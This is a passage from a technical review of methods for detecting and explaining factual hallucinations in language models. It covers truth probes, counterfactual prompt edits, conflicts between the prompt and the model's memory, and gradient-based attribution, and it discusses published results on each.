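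The low scores on associated errors are more informative, because a probe trained on 2,000 examples should have scored well above 0.69 if these hidden states contained a clear and consistent mark of falsehood. That score is still better than chance (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so the result doesn't show that hidden states reflect recall alone.

### Evidence for more than recall

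A negated sentence can link two closely associated names and still be false, as in "The city of Paris is not in France." Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used such sentences to test whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent truth or only likely text. Among negated statements about cities, the true ones tended to be less probable, with a correlation of −0.63 between truth and probability in the 70B model. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some sets of this kind.

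By contrast, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95 per cent accuracy in the 13B and 70B models. A learned link between particular names can't explain that transfer.

Marks and Tegmark also changed the hidden states. They subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones, and added the resulting direction to the hidden states of new false statements. In the 13B model, the effect was 0.85 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. This is evidence that the direction causally influences the model's verdict. But a direction taken from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, perhaps because truth and probability almost coincide in the test's vocabulary statements.

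A model might represent truth without being trained to. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones, so that keeping track of truth helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false statements along a direction in its hidden states.

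None of this shows that a model's hidden states represent its own fabrications as false. Marks and Tegmark chose simple statements whose truth or falsity the models had very likely learned, and they note that their tests can't distinguish truth from common belief.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, studied answers that models wrote themselves. They found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at that point reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the last token of the response. Cheang and colleagues seem to have probed the model before it wrote an answer, so they may have missed a signal that appears only once the answer is written.

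Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases, with large gains even on questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. The subject's popularity cannot explain these gains, because all 30 answers concern the same subject, and a preference for the most frequent answer cannot explain them either. This is the best evidence here that hidden states carry information about a particular answer that the model's output does not reflect.

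The probe results from Orgad and colleagues are not evidence of one general truth signal. A probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely did better than the output scores alone, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. The recall account would also predict this exception.

### Errors made with high certainty

A model can also be highly confident in a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in versions of Mistral, Llama and Gemma. They reused the method from the polar bear example, this time putting a short introduction before questions that a model reliably gets right. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. They counted an answer as certain if the model's certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated correct answers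 from errors. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors exceeded it.

In Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the sets of confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random sets of errors of the same size, so these errors are not just noise. The second introduction is a less natural test, though, because it describes a weaker student, Bob, who only needs to pass an exam and is better off guessing than leaving a blank. Some of the mistakes may come from the model imitating Bob.

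*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies a model's errors by both knowledge and certainty. A model may give a wrong answer confidently or hesitantly, whether or not it has the right answer stored. Cheang and colleagues' labels do not show whether the right answer is stored. A model that names Chicago as Obama's birthplace may have Honolulu stored and fail to retrieve it, which would be a confabulation, or it may have learned Chicago as the answer, which would be a misconception.

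*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors across four models, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell to between 0.36 and 0.54 because the method relies on variation between answers. The probes did better on these repeated errors than on Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, possibly because the probes read the completed answer. The two groups of errors also differ, since repeated errors can include a default guess about a name the model doesn't know.

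### Signals from a model that did not write the answer

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a probe can often detect a model's errors without that model's hidden states, which it should need if it is detecting a trace of failed recall. On science questions where Qwen2.5-7B repeated its errors, a probe on that model's own hidden states scored 0.825. When they gave the same questions and answers to two Llama models, a probe scored 0.813 on the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model from another company, and 0.874 on those of Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama models had not produced the answers, so their hidden states can't contain a record of how Qwen arrived at them. Those hidden states may reflect the Llama models' own knowledge of the correct answer, or simply that an answer looks unusual.

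The same is true of answers based on documents. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth for probes on models that only read the responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had found almost every detector near chance on that test set. Some of the improvement comes from pooling tasks with different error rates. Scoring each task separately and averaging the results lowers the 0.894 to 0.859. Even so, a signal this strong is more likely to come from comparing the response with the documents than from the process that wrote it.

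In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined where a probe's information comes from within a single model. They blocked attention to the key words of the question and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. It changed for some answers but hardly changed for others, even when they removed the question entirely and ran the model on its answer alone. These stable predictions were more common for rare entities and for questions the model tended to get wrong.

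A probe that does not use the question cannot check whether the answer fits it. Unless the answer repeats the question's subject, the probe can detect only that this sort of answer is often wrong. Luo and colleagues describe both patterns as ways models encode truthfulness, but the second is better described as a correlate of falsehood.

### What a detector of failed recall can explain

When a probe flags a model's answer that Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, Cheang and colleagues' account offers a partial explanation: little information about her reached the end of the prompt, so the model gave a city that suited the sentence. This does not explain why it gave Portland rather than another city, or why it answered at all. The probe may only have detected that her name is rare, so confirming even the partial explanation requires blocking attention to her name in this particular case.

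Consistent with this account, Kim and colleagues found that, among methods that rely on uncertainty, those using hidden states were better at detecting errors that no rephrasing corrects than errors that some rephrasing corrects. A model can answer every rephrasing of a question wrongly but give different wrong answers, as with an unknown person's birthday, so this result need not contradict the finding that errors that repeat the same wrong answer are hard to detect.

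The same detector usually misses associated errors, and training a model to refuse has a similar limitation. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 to refuse prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations, while keeping its correct answers to other prompts. On new prompts, it refused 82 per cent of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 28 per cent of those that had produced associated ones. The second rate was no higher than its refusal rate on prompts it had previously answered correctly, which was 29.5 per cent. Training directly on associated errors raised their refusal rate only to 33 per cent.

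Explaining why the model answered "Chicago" therefore requires finding out which association produced the answer, and whether the model would have answered differently if the prompt had asked where Obama taught. Measuring whether recall took place does not establish either.

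## Counterfactual prompts

Changing the prompt and running the model again is the most direct way to find out what an answer depends on. A counterfactual prompt differs from the original in one chosen way. If everything else stays fixed, including any random sampling, the edit must have caused any change in the model's behaviour. Researchers write these edits by hand, generate them from templates or ask a model to write them.

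An edit to the prompt is useful when the competing explanations predict different answers. For the model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, replacing "was born" with "taught law" would be a poor test, because the model could answer "Chicago" whether or not it used the verb. "Attended law school" is better, since Obama studied at Harvard, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. If the model still answers "Chicago", it is probably relying on the name and largely ignoring the verb. If it answers "Cambridge", it has used the verb, which makes it more likely that it learned Chicago specifically as his birthplace.

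### Removing a passage

The simplest edit is a deletion. Take a question $Q$, a set of passages $C$ and the model's response $R$. The leave-one-out score of a passage $s_i$ is the fall in the log-probability of the response when that passage is missing:

$$\tau_i=\ln p(R\mid Q,C)-\ln p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\}).$$

Researchers remove a passage from the prompt and measure how likely the model is to produce its original response from the shortened prompt, without generating a new response. Scoring every passage takes one run of the model per passage plus one for the full prompt, which *AttriBoT* (2024) notes can take far more compute than generating the response. The same calculation works for single words, and researchers often call that version occlusion.

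A low score is hard to interpret. In this constructed example, a model answers two questions correctly, and for each question passages A and B both state the answer:

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of the answer: author of *Frankenstein* | Probability of the answer: architect of a village clock tower |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| B only | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| A only | 0.97 | 0.94 |
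| Neither | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Passage A scores 0.01 for the novel and 0.02 for the clock tower, so by this measure it hardly matters to either answer. For the clock tower, this is because B repeats the information, and removing both passages lowers the log-probability by 3.86. For *Frankenstein*, removing both lowers it by only 0.09, because the model can also produce the name from its weights. This small drop doesn't show that the model ignored the passages when it had them, since it may have copied the name from A even though it could have produced it without them.

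Deleting several passages at once helps with the first problem. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) delete random subsets of the sentences in a prompt, measure the probability of the original response each time, and fit a linear model that predicts its log-odds from which sentences remain. Each sentence's weight in the linear model is its attribution score. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, so 32 random subsets were enough for one prompt of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues also distinguish contributive attribution, which looks for the text that led a model to write something, from corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports it. For example, if a model gives a false answer because it misread a passage, the passage contributed to the answer but doesn't support it.

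Random deletion cannot help when the duplicate is in the weights, because deleting text from the prompt does not remove it. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on a set of documents and compared the scores of passages before and after training. Three methods based on the fall in probability, including ContextCite, tended to give lower scores after training. They also adapted four methods to distinguish passages the model had been trained on from new ones. The best was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That test is a little unfair, because its labels record which documents were in the training data, and a model can use a passage in the prompt whether or not it was trained on that passage.

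A large fall in probability shows that the answer depends on the passage, given the rest of the prompt, but not which layers carried the information or whether it is true. The passage about "Oliver Trump", for example, would presumably get a high score.

### Real and invented names

When a model describes a disease that doesn't exist, the natural edit is to change the name, since there is usually no passage to remove. Ardoin and colleagues based their study of Llama 3 8B on this comparison, asking the same kinds of question about real entities, such as insulin, and invented ones, such as a protein called catalophorin. Their 1,510 prompts cover English words, French words, proteins, celebrities, airports, medicine, law and culture. Within each category, only the name changes from prompt to prompt, except in medicine, law and culture, where the question changes too. Chatbots helped to devise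 the names, and the researchers searched the web to check that the invented ones had no major results.

For each prompt they recorded the hidden state at layer 14, at the last token before the answer. They then applied sparse principal component analysis. The ordinary version of this method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using any labels, and the sparse version builds each direction from only some of the 4,096 numbers. With two such directions, every prompt becomes a point in a plane. The researchers found the centre of the points for invented entities and the centre for real ones, mapped both back into the full space and subtracted:

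$$v=\pi^{\dagger}(\bar z_{\text{invented}})-\pi^{\dagger}(\bar z_{\text{real}}).$$

Here $\bar z$ is the centre of a group in the plane, and $\pi^{\dagger}$ is the mapping back. The resulting $v$ is the direction they associate with confabulation.

To see whether the distinction carries over between subjects, they fitted the plane and a simple classifier on one category and tested both on the others. These are the percentages of prompts that the classifier sorted correctly into real and invented, where guessing would give about 50:

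| Training category | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 95.8 | 92 | 95 |
| Culture | 94.6 | 92 | 94 |
| Proteins | 93.9 | 91 | 89 |
| Law | 90.0 | 91 | 94 |
| English words | 89.0 | 81 | 80 |
| French words | 83.6 | 83 | 88 |
| Airports | 74.3 | 68 | 57 |
| Medicine | 51.2 | 92 | 94 |

Most of these classifiers transfer well. In Llama 3, one trained only on celebrities can tell real proteins from invented ones 99 per cent of the time, so it has not just memorised facts about famous people. The exception is medicine, where the direction found in Llama 3 was no better than guessing. Yet a classifier trained on the seven other categories sorted the medical prompts with 92.5 per cent accuracy, so the hidden states contained the distinction and the method missed it. Sparse principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation, which in the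 medical prompts apparently reflected some other difference. Varied questions alone can't explain this, because the questions in the law and culture prompts also vary, and the medical prompts work well in both Qwen models.

Ardoin and colleagues write that the larger Qwen model gives better detection, but the two models both average 86 per cent over the eight categories.

They also ran a control to check that the classifier was not merely detecting whether a name is known. They trained it on the same celebrity names with questions that need no facts, then tested it on ordinary questions from the other categories. It scored 50.3 per cent when trained on a question asking for the last letter of the name and 47.8 per cent when trained on one asking whether the name rhymes with "Morning", compared with 90 to 94 per cent for three questions about the person. They conclude that the method captures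 the model's response to a request for facts, and not just whether the name is known.

The control is weaker than it looks, because a failure may only mean that the method picked the wrong direction. Medical questions need facts and also produced a score near 50. Asking for the name in reverse order also needs no facts, but it gave 71 per cent. Training on the biographies and testing on the last-letter questions would be more informative. If the direction still separated real names from invented ones, it would be tracking familiarity.

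### What steering changed

Ardoin and colleagues then added a multiple of the celebrity direction, $\alpha v$, to the hidden states at layer 14 while the model answered prompts from all eight categories. Negative values of $\alpha$ made Llama 3 less likely to supply information about invented entities. When asked about the fictional "Provisional Equity Amendment Act of 1967", the unaltered model described a measure against inequality in South Africa. At $\alpha=-5$ it answered that the act did not appear to be real, and at $\alpha=8$ it described an American property law. As $\alpha$ increased above zero, confabulation became more frequent and then less frequent, possibly because the added vector disrupted the text.

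The effect on real entities was much smaller. At moderate values the model kept answering questions about them, and it started to deny knowing them only at extreme values. Ardoin and colleagues take this as a sign that factual recall withstands steering better than confabulation does, but their score doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. They used Llama 3 as the judge, and their example instructions tell it to decide only whether a text contains some information on the topic or admits to having none. The judge agreed with human labels 95 per cent of the time on this narrower question. The steered model's answers about real entities could therefore have become less accurate without affecting the score.

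### An invented name is not always an invented answer

The larger problem is the way the study sorts its prompts. It labels each prompt by whether the entity exists, and the model's answer plays no part. Four of its own examples show where this goes wrong:

| Question about | Llama 3's answer | Label in the study | Did the model make something up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Birth of Venus* | Botticelli painted it | Retrieval | No |
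| Hangzhou airport | Over 1.5 million passengers a day | Retrieval | Almost certainly |
| A film called *Echoes of a Silent Moon* | There is no evidence of such a film | Confabulation | No |
| A protein called chlorokinase | An enzyme with a key role in photosynthesis | Confabulation | Yes |

The figure for Hangzhou would mean about 550 million passengers a year, several times the traffic of the busiest airport in the world.

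A perfect detector of unfamiliar names would score 100 per cent on these labels, but among the invented names it might do no better than chance at telling fabricated answers from refusals. This worry is realistic because a subject's popularity on Wikipedia predicts some kinds of error almost as well as a probe does.

A fairer comparison would use only invented names and contrast the prompts that led to a fabrication with those that led to a refusal. For example, three of the invented airport names differ only in the city. Llama 3 placed "London Bao'an International Airport" in the heart of London and gave it 250,000 passengers a day. Its answers identified the Istanbul and Göteborg versions as fictional but still estimated how many passengers each would serve if it were real. None of the three exists, so absence from the training data alone cannot explain why the model fabricated details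 about one and identified the others as fictional. Hidden states from many such pairs could show whether anything besides familiarity predicts the fabrication.

The steering results remain relevant because they concern the model's answers. Steering along the direction changed the answer from an invented law to a denial that the law existed. This would also happen if the direction encoded familiarity and later layers used it to determine whether the model answers.

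### Setting the prompt against memory

Replacing a passage in the prompt can separate the passage's influence from that of the model's weights, which deleting the passage does not. If the new passage gives a different answer from the one stored in the weights, the response indicates which source the model followed.

Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, built a dataset called Fakepedia for this purpose. They began with 5,327 facts that an older model, GPT-2 XL, could complete correctly. For each fact they chose four false alternatives of the right type that the model considered least likely, and had GPT-3.5 write encyclopedia-style paragraphs asserting them. One paragraph presents Apple's iOS 8 as a Nintendo product. After filtering, 6,090 paragraphs remained. Other models then read a paragraph and chose between its answer and the true one. The table gives the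 percentage of cases in which they chose the paragraph's answer:

| Model | Instructed to use only the paragraph | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92 | 90 |
| Llama 2 7B | 22 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 84 | 70 |
| Llama 2 70B | 90 | 73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 1 |

These models are long out of date, but the spread in their results shows that a passage that determines one model's answer may have almost no effect on another's. The form of the question also matters. Llama 2 7B followed the paragraph in 59 per cent of cases when it had to complete a sentence instead of choosing between two options.

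Monea and colleagues also examined the internal values of GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They replaced the subject's tokens, such as "iOS 8", with a meaningless token, which lowered the probability of the model's answer. They then restored the original internal values at one token position at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. Restoring the feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject had a large effect when the model's answer had contradicted the paragraph, which fits earlier evidence that these layers store facts. When the model had followed the paragraph, no single part stood out. A classifier using 18 of these measurements distinguished the two kinds of GPT-2 XL answer with 92.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.3 per cent for one that used only the answer's probabilities.

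Fakepedia's weakness is that its false facts are deliberately unlikely, and some are absurd. A model that rejects the claim that iOS 8 is a Nintendo product may have processed the paragraph fully and still given the more sensible answer.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often systems that cite retrieved passages answer from memory instead. They replaced one value in the passages, usually a year, and asked the question again. When the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B gave that year, but it still dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1037 when the passages gave 1866. The researchers count the second kind of answer as coming from memory. For this model, the share of such answers was 4.6 per cent when they changed the year by two to five years, 8.2 per cent at 18 to 40 years and 16.3 per cent at 120 to 200. The test partly measures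 how believable the edit is, as they acknowledge, so the smallest change gives the best estimate.

The first results were too high because the edits changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Editing the titles as well, and dropping cases where the question itself contained the value, lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent. In a quarter of cases, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave a response the test had not allowed for, in which it repeated the false value, supplied the true one and said that the source looked wrong. For example, when the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it suggested that there was an error in the information provided.

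This experiment also checks removal scores. Abbas and colleagues tested how well various measures predicted which answers came from memory. Leave-one-out scores reached AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested. The best measures compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. Even these mostly detect whether the model knows the value, which doesn't establish that it answered from memory. Without any passage, Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values, like the author of *Frankenstein* in the constructed example, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of them.

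Citations also don't reliably show where an answer came from. The four largest models attached a citation to between 89 and 100 per cent of the answers they gave from memory, although the edited passages no longer contained the value. In an earlier test, reported in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), researchers took statements that Cohere's Command R+ had already written, added them to other documents and found cases where the model then cited those documents. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) put the share of unfaithful citations at roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.

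### Sources without a conflict

Every test of this kind creates a conflict between the prompt and the model's memory, and a model may handle such a conflict differently from an ordinary question. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes some evidence for this from a study of attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. Heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured memory could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

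In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) avoid the conflict by leaving the model only one source for each answer. They took passages from Wikipedia and used three kinds of prompt to test whether a model could name a person, place or thing in each passage without seeing it. If it could, they had GPT-4o mini delete every mention of the name, so that the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in the passage. They then ended each passage with a cue such as "The author of the novel is named" and recorded the model's hidden states as it completed the sentence.

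A linear probe on a weighted mix of layers distinguished the two cases in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers given only the words of the passages reached 0.65 to 0.68, so the two sets of prompts differ in vocabulary as well as source. This difference is hard to avoid, because names a model learned in training tend to appear in different kinds of text from names it didn't learn.

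The probe also scored 92 to nearly 100 per cent on two other question sets. Those figures mean little alone, because one set always includes a relevant passage and the other never includes any, so a rule that only checked for a passage would be right every time. Brink and colleagues therefore ran three further tests on questions that the model could answer from memory:

| Passage in the prompt | Result |
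|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Probe chose memory in 92% of cases |
| Unrelated, but containing the words of the answer | Probe chose memory in 72% |
| Relevant | Probe chose the prompt in 87% |

The first result shows that the probe does more than detect whether a passage is present. The last shows that it does more than detect familiar facts, since all of these facts were familiar and the probe still identified the prompt as the source. In the middle case, inserting the answer's words lowered the probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points, which suggests that it relies partly on repeated text. The model may also have copied the answer from the unrelated passage in some of these cases, so that correct probe outputs were counted as errors.

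Knowing whether an answer came from the passage or from memory helps explain some errors. Brink and colleagues found that when a model knew a fact but the probe traced its answer to an irrelevant passage, the risk of error rose by up to about 70 per cent. When the answer was in the passage but the model apparently relied on memory, the risk rose by about 30 per cent. Many answers that came from the appropriate source were still wrong.

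A confabulation fits neither of the probe's two labels. Llama 3 had no passage about Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder to copy from and no fact about it to recall, yet the probe must still give its answer one of the labels. The same method could produce examples of confabulation by deleting names that the model does not know. The model would then have neither source, and anything it wrote in place of the name, other than an admission that it did not know, would be a guess.

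## Gradient attributions to the words of the prompt

Testing a model with edited prompts takes at least one run per edit, but gradients can score every word of a prompt at once. After the model computes its answer, a second calculation works backwards through the layers to find the gradient of one chosen output number with respect to each input number. An attribution method turns these gradients into one score per token. Researchers have used the scores to display what an answer depended on and to detect hallucinations.

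### From gradients to scores

Let $x_n$ be the vector for token $n$ at the model's input, and $F$ the output number to explain, such as the logit of "Chicago". The gradient of $F$ with respect to $x_n$ is also a vector, with one rate for each number in $x_n$. The method called gradient times input multiplies each rate by the corresponding number and adds up the products:

$$a_n=x_n\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_n}.$$

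This estimates how much $F$ would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming that $F$ kept changing at its present rate all the way. In a deep network that assumption is often badly wrong. Integrated gradients, the best-known alternative, averages the rate along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

$$a_n=(x_n-x'_n)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_n}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

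Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call a method complete if its scores always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input:

$$\sum_n a_n=F(x)-F(x').$$

Integrated gradients has this property because of the chain rule. Multiplying each gradient by $x_n-x'_n$ and summing over the tokens gives the rate at which $F$ changes along the path, and integrating that rate over the path gives the total change in $F$. Gradient times input is not guaranteed to have this property.

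The guarantee takes a lot of computation. For a response of $M$ tokens, gradient times input needs $M$ backward calculations, and integrated gradients multiplies that by the number of points it samples along the path (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Usable XAI*). With 50 points and a response of 100 tokens, integrated gradients needs 5,000 backward calculations.

### Three scores for the same function

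A function of two inputs is enough to show how far the methods can differ:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2).$$

The input $(1,1)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ resembles the question about the village clock tower, where two passages contained the architect's name and either was enough to answer it.

At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so a small change to either input doesn't change the output. Both gradients are zero, and so is gradient times input. Along the path from the baseline, both inputs equal $\alpha$ and the function is $\min(1,2\alpha)$. Each gradient is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Integrated gradients gives each input this score, and the two scores add up to 1, the full change in output. Occlusion removes one input, which leaves the other at 1 and the output unchanged.

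| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | Does the output respond to small changes in this input? |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | What share of the change from the baseline belongs to this input? |
| Removing one input | 0 | 0 | Would the output differ without this input? |

All of these scores are correct, but they measure different things. It would be a mistake to take 0.5 to mean that the output would halve without the passage, or a zero gradient to mean that the passages played no part. The first and last rows match only by coincidence. At $(1,\,0.5)$ the gradients are still zero, but removing the inputs one at a time gives 0.5 and 0, while integrated gradients gives 0.67 and 0.33.

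### Choosing a baseline, a target and a rival answer

A common baseline sets every input vector to zero. Neither this baseline nor the points between it and the prompt correspond to real words, so the method averages gradients over inputs unlike any the model was trained on. The baseline can also be real text. Suppose the prompt is "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and the baseline differs only in the name. Every other word then scores zero, because $x_n-x'_n=0$, and the whole change in the model's output is divided among the tokens of the name. With a baseline of zeros, "born" and "city" would get nonzero scores too.

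If the baseline differs from the prompt in a single token, completeness means that token's score equals $F(x)-F(x')$, which two runs of the model would give without any gradients. Integrated gradients therefore adds information only when it divides a change among several tokens. Completeness fixes the total of those scores but does not show that the division is right.

The choice of which output to explain matters just as much. A response has many tokens, and the first is often uninformative, such as "The" or a line break. Wu and colleagues score each prompt token against each response token. They then rescale the scores, because words like "the" and "is" often get much larger scores than words with more meaning, and combine them for the whole response. In their example, a user asks about the French president in 1250 and the model answers that there was none. The scores link "There was no"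 mainly to "Who" and "president", and the end of the answer to "1250". Wu and colleagues note that this agrees with human understanding. Such agreement makes an explanation plausible, but to be faithful it must also describe the computation that produced the answer.

Researchers must also choose between a token's logit and its probability. If $z$ is the token's logit and $p$ its probability, then

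$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z}=p(1-p),$$

which is 0.09 at $p=0.9$ but only 0.0099 at $p=0.99$. Plain gradients of the probability therefore almost vanish when the model is very sure of its answer, including when it is sure and wrong. The logit doesn't have this cap, although other parts of the network can saturate in a similar way.

A score for "Chicago" alone has another weakness, which is that it also counts words that favour any city. Subtracting the logit of a rival answer removes their contribution. Here are some made-up integrated gradients, with a baseline at which "Chicago" and "Honolulu" have equal logits:

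| Words in the prompt | Score for "Chicago" | Score for "Honolulu" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| was born in | 0.5 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| the city of | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 6.1 | 0.4 |

The model prefers Chicago by 0.4, which makes it about 1.5 times as likely as Honolulu. The difference shows that "was born in" favoured Honolulu, but that the name favoured Chicago more strongly. One would expect this pattern from an error based on a strong but misleading association. The first column alone suggests instead that "the city of" contributed much to the choice of Chicago and that "was born in" mildly supported it.

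The rival token can also come from an abstention. For the invented disorder, one could compare the first token of the fabricated answer with the first token of a denial. The scores would then be about why the model answered at all, which is closer to the question of confabulation than why it chose "headaches" over "fatigue".

### Attributions as detectors

Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024), in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, expected a correct answer to depend on a few words of the question and a hallucination to depend on many. One pair of questions to Falcon-40B fits this. When the model correctly placed the resort town of Sliema in Malta, the attributions concentrated on "town" and "island". When it wrongly named Robert the Bruce as the man made guardian of Scotland in 1297, they spread over the whole question. (The right answer is William Wallace.)

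The researchers tested six models with 7 to 40 billion parameters on trivia and on questions about capitals, company founders and birthplaces. They trained a separate classifier on each of four signals. These are the AUROCs over the six models and five test sets, one of which combined all the questions:

| Input to the classifier | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.34–0.68 |
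| Output probabilities | 0.66 | 0.59–0.72 |
| Self-attention scores | 0.72 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Feed-forward activations | 0.73 | 0.64–0.82 |

The abstract reports AUROCs of up to 0.80 for classifiers that use these signals, but the high scores come from attention and activations. Integrated gradients did no better than guessing on average. The prediction about spread also failed on the three narrower topics, where the attributions were on average slightly more concentrated for hallucinations.

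Some of the scores are too low to be explained by the absence of a signal. On capitals, integrated gradients scored 0.34 for OPT-6.7B and 0.35 for OpenLLaMA 7B. With about 2,000 test questions, a useless classifier would usually score between 0.47 and 0.53. Training and test questions came from the same random split, so a real pattern should not reverse between them. A fault in the training or scoring seems more likely, though Snyder and colleagues treat these results as no better than chance.

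The experiment was also a weak test of attributions, because its target was the first token of the response, which was a line break in 96 per cent of cases. The scores therefore concerned why Falcon-40B started a new line, and had little to do with why it went on to name Robert the Bruce. Snyder and colleagues chose integrated gradients partly because its scores add up to the output. But they then reduced each token's vector of values to its length, which discards the signs, so the scores no longer add up. A fairer test would target the tokens that contain the answer. The activations at the same line break did predict errors, which is consistent with the evidence that probes can detect signs of an error before an answer begins.

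### Attributions from a different model

Wu and colleagues tried to detect ChatGPT's hallucinations. Its gradients are not public, so they gave its prompts and responses to two open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, and computed a version of gradient times input on those models. They reasoned that a model asked for a story about the fictitious King Renoit may respond to "tell me a story" and neglect the name. They averaged the attributions over each part of speech in the prompt, such as nouns or verbs, and trained a classifier on the averages.

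Vicuna's gradients don't show how ChatGPT reached its answer, so they can't explain ChatGPT's errors. They could still help to detect those errors, as Llama's hidden states did for Qwen's answers.

The detection results are weaker than their accuracy suggests. The classifier reached an accuracy of 70 per cent with either model, close to the 73 per cent of a method that used GPT-4. But random guessing had a precision of 88 per cent, so about 88 per cent of the test responses must have been hallucinations, and labelling every response a hallucination would have been more accurate than any of these methods. The published figures also imply that the Vicuna version flagged 74 per cent of the hallucinations but also about 60 per cent of the sound responses. The Mistral version barely distinguished the two, with rates of 75 and about 70 per cent.

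In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues explained Vicuna's own answers, which makes the attributions more relevant. The questions came from a reading test in which people had marked the relevant sentences of each passage. A classifier was given Vicuna's answer and some of the text, and predicted whether the answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.63 with the full passage, 0.72 with only the sentences that got the highest attributions, and 0.73 with the sentences people had marked. The attributions evidently picked out useful sentences. But the classifier was given the sentences themselves, so it may have succeeded by comparing the answer with them. The experiment also did not test whether choosing sentences by their similarity to the question would work as well.

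### When the prompt contains the source

The most developed detector of this kind is for answers that draw on retrieved documents. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, January 2026) uses layer-wise relevance propagation instead of integrated gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score of an output token and passes it back through the network to the prompt. At each layer, it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays nearly constant.

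Hu and colleagues split the documents and the response into fragments, roughly sentences or lines. For each response fragment, they average the attributions from its content words, such as nouns, verbs and negations, to each earlier content word. The fragment's link to an earlier fragment is the highest of these averages among the earlier fragment's words. The strongest links form a graph that connects each part of the response to parts of the documents and to earlier parts of the response. A small language model, already trained to judge whether two texts agree, then uses the linked fragments to classify each response fragment as a hallucination or not.

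One response in the study describes making sesame milk by grinding the seeds and mixing the powder with water, and cites the second of three passages for this. The first passage mentions that sesame milk can be made, but none of the three explains how. The graph links the claim to the first and third passages and to earlier parts of the response, not to the second passage, which the response cites.

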